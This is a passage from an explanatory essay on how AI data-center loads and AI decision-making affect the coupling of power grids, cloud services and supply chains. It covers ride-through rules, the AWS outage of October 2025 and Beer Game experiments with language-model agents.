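AI training causes its own swings in demand because thousands of chips work in step. They all calculate at nearly full power, then all draw less while they exchange results. In their 2024 paper on the Llama 3 models, which they trained on up to 16,000 chips, Meta's engineers reported that this could change a data center's demand almost instantly by tens of megawatts. That is around a hundredth of the demand that left the grid in Virginia, but the swings repeat for as long as training lasts.

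Generators in distant regions naturally sway against each other, typically once every one to ten seconds. A load that pulses at the same rate can strengthen the sway, as well-timed pushes do for a child on a swing. ESIG, an association of grid engineers, lists these oscillations among the risks from large loads, along with faster ones that can strain a turbine's shaft. Its warning is general and includes no measurements of grid oscillations caused by AI training. Engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia proposed remedies in 2025, including batteries and filler calculations that keep the chips busy during pauses. The filler is simple to add but wastes electricity.

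### Ride-through rules

A ride-through rule specifies which disturbances a customer's equipment must stay connected through and how soon its demand must return afterwards. It loosens the coupling by keeping a brief dip from causing a long loss of demand. Batteries can power the servers for a second or two during the dip, provided the site then returns to grid power.

NERC's first step was to issue an alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control*, on May 4, 2026. The alert set out seven "essential actions" for grid planners and operators rather than data centers. Recipients had to acknowledge the alert and report on their progress, but it does not require them to take the actions and contains no threat of penalties, although some of the press called the actions mandatory. The actions include collecting each data center's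 protection settings, installing fault recorders, testing new sites with voltage 10% above and below normal where possible, and asking whether a site does AI training, other AI work, cryptocurrency mining or ordinary computing.

On July 16, six days before the Virginia event, FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) ordered NERC to file enforceable standards by the end of the year and a plan for further ones by March 2027. The drafts that NERC (2026) opened for comment in August cover modeling data, communications and the coordination of protection equipment. Minimum ride-through requirements are due only in the second phase, in 2027. In May, NERC was considering sites of 20 megawatts and up, but by October the proposal covered only those of at least 50 megawatts connected at 100 kilovolts or more, according to Walton's (2026) Utility Dive article,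 *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*.

NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to the federal regulator in November, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026). PJM's proposal (PJM, 2026) does include ride-through and would take effect on January 16, 2027. Slides for an earlier version, *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements* (Egan and Choi, 2026), show how it would work. During a shallow voltage dip, a site may reduce its demand only in proportion to the dip. During a deep one, it may reduce demand as much as it needs to. In both cases, it must return to more than 90% of its earlier demand within two seconds of the voltage returning to normal. It must also keep drawing power whenever frequency is between 58.8 and 61.2 hertz, a range far wider than the swing on July 22.

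PJM maintains that these rules would have reduced the July event's effects if data centers had followed them. That is plausible for a single dip, but the Virginia sites faced six short circuits in 81 seconds. The September slides set limits on how deep and long a dip may be but don't state how many dips in a row a site must survive. Dominion requires a site to ride through at least six reclosing attempts of 50 to 70 milliseconds each. American Electric Power, another utility in PJM's territory, requires a site to ride through only two consecutive disturbances. A rule about single dips won't keep a data center connected if the site can survive any one dip but disconnects after counting three.

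Texas moved first, and state regulators approved its standard in July 2026. The standard resembles PJM's proposal, and both allow two seconds for recovery. A draft from MISO, the grid operator for much of the Midwest, allows one. Texas and PJM differ more in how they treat existing sites. Texas exempts those that were running, had approval to connect or had signed a connection agreement by mid-November 2025, and delays full enforcement for some moderate dips until 2028. PJM would give existing sites a year to comply. PJM's *Draft of Ride Through Tariff and Manual Revisions for Large Computational Loads* (2026), from September, would also have let PJM demand faster action from a site contributing to instability.

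Exempting existing sites spares their owners an expensive refit, but the sites that disconnected in Virginia were all existing ones, so a similar exemption there would have left the problem in place. ESIG argues for setting requirements early because applying them later to wind and solar plants proved costly and technically difficult. Cooper (2026), in *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability*, writes that the first sites built to the Texas standard are about to start operating, and that firm rules needn't slow construction. Those sites have not yet experienced a serious fault, and Cooper runs ON.energy, an energy storage company that stands to gain from such rules.

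## What changes when AI runs grids, networks and supply chains

A data center affects the grid through the power it draws, whatever its servers are computing. AI can also affect infrastructure by making or shaping decisions that people used to make. The argument that this tightens coupling combines four claims: AI acts faster than people can intervene, reduces slack, leads many operators to make the same mistake at once, and connects systems that used to be separate.

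### Four claims about AI and coupling

Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, argue in *SoK* (2026) that physical failures spread between infrastructures over hours, which gives operators time to respond, whereas failures that pass through AI could spread at the speed of software. This contrast is overstated for power grids, where ordinary protection equipment already acts faster than people can, as it did in Virginia. AI would make more difference in slower work, such as scheduling generators, ordering parts or restarting a failed computer service, where people still have minutes or days to catch a mistake.

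The claim about slack extends Perrow's complaint that deregulated electricity trading filled power lines that utilities had kept free for emergencies. Part of the reasoning comes from *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025), which argues that developers often design AI to optimize a single objective at the expense of whatever that objective leaves out. The paper is about the environment, but a spare transformer could be cut for the same reason if the software counts the cost of keeping it and ignores what it would save in a storm. A manager with a spreadsheet can make the same cut, so this is a stronger argument against badly chosen objectives than against AI.

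Foundation models are large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many different jobs. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) warn in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* that safety failures in systems built on the same foundation model may be correlated. Schön and colleagues apply this to infrastructure, where reliance on a few models and platforms could expose unconnected sectors to the same failure.

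All three works claim that AI creates new links. Thapa and colleagues describe software connections that traditional models of interdependency leave out. For example, an error in an AI demand forecast could change which power plants run, and so affect the equipment that protects the lines. Kolt and colleagues add that AI working in a closed environment probably poses less severe risks, because its errors have fewer ways to spread beyond it.

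In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a paper mostly about much larger catastrophes, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) separate common-cause failures from cascades and point out that correlation alone doesn't demonstrate a cascade. The two need different evidence. Shared models are a common-cause problem, so to show that they endanger the grid, a researcher would have to find out which operators use the same model and whether it fails for all of them under the same conditions. To show that AI causes cascades, the researcher would have to trace a failure from one system to the next. Thapa and colleagues don't make this distinction clear, because they list shared models as a form of "cross-system propagation".

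There is little evidence of either kind. Of the 226 sources that Thapa and colleagues reviewed, 157 dealt with new abilities for attackers and defenders and only 23 with failures spreading between systems. They call the evidence on spreading failures sparse and caution that the counts show what researchers have written about, which may differ from what happens most. Schön and colleagues rely on a literature review and six interviews. Two of the interviews, both with specialists in waste-sorting robots, count somewhat against the fear of uniformity. One specialist found that a model trained at one plant failed at another nearby, and the other's company had given up on a single model for all kinds of waste. Where local conditions differ that much, operators may end up with different models even if no one plans for variety.

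### AI in the control room

How much these claims matter for grids depends on whether AI only advises operators or also acts. Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026), in *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, interviewed 32 managers and specialists at 27 Australian communications, energy and water organizations between December 2025 and April 2026. The researchers describe official adoption of advanced AI as cautious and tightly controlled. But interviewees at 26 of the organizations reported that staff used AI tools without approval, and the remaining organization had blocked such tools early. Some of the users were administrators with special access to computer systems.

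The staff were asking chatbots for help and then doing the work themselves. The interviewees reported no unapproved AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and no unapproved use in safety-critical work. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues also found no major incidents. But managers can't see everything their staff do, and the findings on unapproved tools don't cover what approved software does in control rooms.

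AI can also tighten coupling when it only gives advice. Thapa and colleagues imagine a grid company whose AI assistant draws on manuals, maintenance records and notes about the network. Wrong information gets into one of these sources, and during an emergency the assistant recommends a switching action that looks reasonable but is unsafe. A tired operator accepts it, and other software reuses the same wrong information. Sienicki and Sienicki say that for oversight to be real, a human reviewer needs usable evidence, time to assess it, the authority to intervene and a way to change the outcome. The operator in the scenario has formal authority throughout but no time to check the recommendation, while FirstEnergy's operators in 2003 had the authority but lacked the evidence.

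The consultancy Gartner makes a much bolder claim about AI in control. *Misconfigured AI Will Shut Down National Critical Infrastructure in a G20 Country* (2026) predicts that this will happen by 2028. In its hypothetical example, a badly configured model mistakes ordinary demand for instability and needlessly cuts off customers across whole regions. The press release cites no past blackout that AI caused. It gives no method or probability and doesn't define how large or long a shutdown would have to be, so the prediction will be hard to score even after 2028.

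The trade publication CybersecAsia criticized the missing method behind Gartner's prediction and argued that infrastructure disruptions have rarely begun with AI errors alone. It cited the 2021 shutdown of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel pipeline, whose operators stopped the flow as a precaution after criminals attacked the company's office computers. Gartner attributes the failure it predicts to "a flawed update script, or a misplaced decimal", mistakes that can also bring down automation that contains no AI.

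### The Amazon outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other companies, suffered such a failure late on October 19, 2025. It disrupted Slack, Snapchat and Atlassian, among others, according to ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025). The trouble started in DynamoDB, a database in Northern Virginia that many other AWS services need. Programs find the database through DNS, the internet's directory of addresses. One piece of software regularly drew up a new plan of addresses, and three independent copies of another applied the plans, so that the work could continue if one copy failed. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes what went wrong:

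1. One copy checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, and then ran into unusually long delays.
2. A second copy applied a much newer plan and started deleting old ones.
3. The first copy, relying on a check that was now out of date, replaced the new plan with its old one.
4. The second copy deleted that old plan as part of its cleanup, and every address for the database disappeared.
5. The deletion also left the system unable to apply any further plan, so engineers had to repair it by hand.

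Each part worked as intended. The backup copies and the cleanup were both sensible precautions, but they combined in a way the designers had apparently not foreseen, which is what Perrow meant by complex interaction.

Engineers identified the cause in 50 minutes and restored the addresses at 2:25 a.m. Pacific time, a little over two and a half hours after the failure. The disruption then continued for almost twelve more hours, because other services had fallen behind or lost track of their equipment:

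| What failed | Why | What engineers did |
|---|---|---|
| Starting new servers | Management software had lost its registrations of physical machines, and tried to renew so many at once that the attempts expired | Limited incoming work and restarted the management computers; registrations were complete at 5:28 a.m. |
| Network settings for new servers | A backlog of updates had built up | Reduced the load; delays ended by 10:36 a.m. |
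| Load balancers, which share traffic among servers | Health checks rejected new servers still waiting for network settings, and automatic failover then removed working capacity | Switched off automatic failover at 9:36 a.m. |

The failure cascaded within AWS, but Slack and Snapchat suffered a common-cause failure, since neither brought down the other. The load balancers, a protective system, also made the disturbance worse. Thapa and colleagues expect this danger from AI, but here it took only an automatic rule acting on misleading readings.

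Some links turned out to be loose. Servers that were already running stayed healthy, and customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those copies, although updates to and from Virginia lagged. Other links were tighter than customers could have known. For about an hour and a half, some users of Redshift, an AWS data-analysis service, couldn't run queries anywhere in the world, because a defect made the software rely on a system in Virginia.

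AWS attributes all this to ordinary automation, so the outage supports the claims about speed and hidden links but does not show that AI makes either worse. It is relevant to AI to the extent that companies give AI agents the same authority to change addresses, restart machines or remove capacity.

### The outages of November 2026

A year later, a series of apparently unrelated outages looked at first like one large failure. Microsoft's email and office services went down on November 11, 2026. Two days later, a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration stopped departures across the United States for more than four hours. JPMorgan Chase had banking delays on November 16, and Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency had outages the next day. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, report for the Associated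 Press that the government and the companies found no evidence of a link or of a cyberattack. Microsoft blamed its outage on a hidden defect in a network fix and ruled out AI. On this evidence, the outages coincided by chance and were neither a cascade nor a common-cause failure.

AI did have an indirect part in at least one of these outages. AI had recently helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language many websites use, and organizations hurried to install the fixes. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some NSA systems did not come back up after this patching. The NSA said the outage occurred during routine maintenance.

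Operators need time to test a software fix before installing it, and that time is a form of slack. When AI finds flaws faster, they must either test for less time or leave known flaws unfixed for longer. Many operators will also be changing the same software in the same week, so a faulty fix could disable their systems together even if none of them uses AI. The NSA outage is a single case that rests on one official's explanation, but it is a more concrete example of AI reducing slack than any in the general arguments.

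### AI agents in a simulated supply chain

The best measurements come from supply chains, because researchers can let AI agents run one in simulation. They use the Beer Game, a business-school exercise from the 1960s. A retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide every week how much to order from the next firm up the chain. Shipments usually take two weeks, only the retailer sees what customers buy, and the players can't talk to each other. Unsold stock and unfilled orders both cost money. People playing the game tend to overreact to shortages, so a small rise in customer demand becomes a large swing in orders at the factory, a pattern economists call the bullwhip effect.

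In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) put an AI agent in each of the four positions and ran the 25-week game 30 times for each model. They compared the costs with those of more than 100 students who had played under the same conditions. The best arrangement, which used the small model Qwen-3 4B, cut average costs by up to 80%.

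The averages hid large differences between runs. With the model GPT-5 mini and no special safeguards, the average cost was 3,927 but the worst run cost 8,644. To find out where such differences came from, Long and colleagues split the variance of a firm's orders into two parts:

Var(order) = variance passed on from customer demand + variance from the agents' own decisions

The researchers fixed customer demand at four units a week in every run, which makes the first part zero, and ran the game repeatedly with the same model and instructions. The retailer's orders differed only modestly from run to run, but the differences were larger farther up the chain and grew as the weeks passed. One slightly odd order changed the stocks and shipments that the other agents saw, and their responses changed the next week's decisions. This cascade began with AI decisions and needed no outside shock, although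 each firm in the game had only one possible supplier.

The instability remained when the researchers had the agents choose each order by majority vote among 10 answers from the same model, and then among 100. They concluded that the model had a poor ordering policy, which repetition only reproduced. The result also matters for the claim about shared models, because a hundred copies of one model are a weak check on each other.

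Further training worked much better. After practice on simulated supply chains, Qwen's average cost fell from 1,585 to 952, and the cost of its worst run fell from 2,847 to 1,353. The researchers got these results by training one model on experience from all four positions. When they trained a separate model for each firm on that firm's costs alone, the extreme orders persisted. The supply chain was therefore most stable when every firm used the same model. That arrangement is also the most exposed to a common-cause failure if the model has a flaw that went undetected in training.

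In a second experiment, *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran DeepSeek and GPT agents through 20 rounds of the game, 32 times for each arrangement. The agents amplified orders along the chain, as people do, but the average variance of their orders was between 29 and 58, compared with 1,148 and 8,434 in two human studies. Most of that gap came from a few people whose orders varied wildly. The typical agent was only somewhat steadier than the typical person, with median variances of 12 to 23 for agents and 20 to 31 for people. The agents' variance fell further when they could see stocks and backlogs along the whole chain.

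Jiang and colleagues also tested a simple formula that adjusts stock to recent demand, and it produced no statistically significant amplification. A firm worried mainly about order swings might do better with the formula than with AI or people.

### How AI could loosen coupling

The supply-chain results support the case that AI can contain failure, since agents that avoid panic orders cause less disruption for their suppliers. The broader case rests on better forecasts, earlier detection, faster restoration and local control. Good forecasts of demand or wind leave more reserve for unexpected events, and early detection restores some of the response time that operators lose to tight coupling. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that AI can help infrastructure operators detect and respond to problems, but offer no measurements.

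The AWS outage gives a rough idea of how much time faster detection could save. If software had identified the missing addresses at once, it would have saved 50 minutes of an outage that lasted about fourteen and a half hours. The indirect saving might have been larger. Registrations of physical machines expired gradually while the database was down, so a shorter failure would have left fewer to renew and perhaps prevented the overload that followed. Even an alarm raised within a second is of little use, though, if staff then spend an hour deciding whether to believe it. Thapa and colleagues want operators to judge such tools by the time from the start of a failure to its containment.

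Local control could stop a failure from spreading by isolating the affected area, as circuit breakers already do for a single line, but it is hard to know which area to isolate. AWS's automatic failover, which was meant to isolate faulty equipment, also removed healthy equipment. Korkali's simulations assumed that the control center never miscalculated, and that assumption would need evidence before it could be applied to an AI controller.

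### Limits on AI's authority and what they cost

Thapa and colleagues propose "bounded deployment", in which an AI system has narrow permissions, can reach only certain other systems, and needs human approval for some actions, which operators must be able to reverse. People have time to approve tomorrow's generator schedule, but not an action needed when a breaker has 50 milliseconds to clear a fault, so the limits on fast actions have to be in place beforehand.

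Simple limits set in advance can curb overreaction. Long and colleagues gave each agent a fixed budget that its orders could not exceed. Because the cap stopped panic buying, total costs fell by 25% with GPT-5 mini and 41% with Llama 4 Maverick. They fell by only 3% with Qwen, whose agents did less panic buying. In a real shortage, though, the same cap could block a large order that was justified. After its outage, AWS similarly began limiting how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail. When equipment is actually broken, some of it will therefore stay in service longer.

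Gartner recommends testing changes on a detailed simulation first and having an override that lets authorized staff take control from the AI. The override costs little, but someone has to be able to do the work once the AI is off. AWS's engineers had no established procedure for the overload in their server-management software and tried several fixes before one worked. Long and colleagues look forward to AI taking over routine ordering so that people can concentrate on strategy. But the California grid operators whom Roe and Schulman studied could improvise because they handled the grid every day. A company that wants a working manual fallback must keep paying people to practice a job that the AI normally does, which uses up part of the savings that made the AI attractive.

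Using several suppliers protects against a flaw in any one model or cloud service. But each additional supplier brings another contract, another system to test and more staff training, and every connection between suppliers' systems is another possible point of failure. Two AI products from different companies may also be adapted from the same foundation model or run in the same cloud region, so both could fail at once. A buyer who doesn't ask about this may overestimate the protection.
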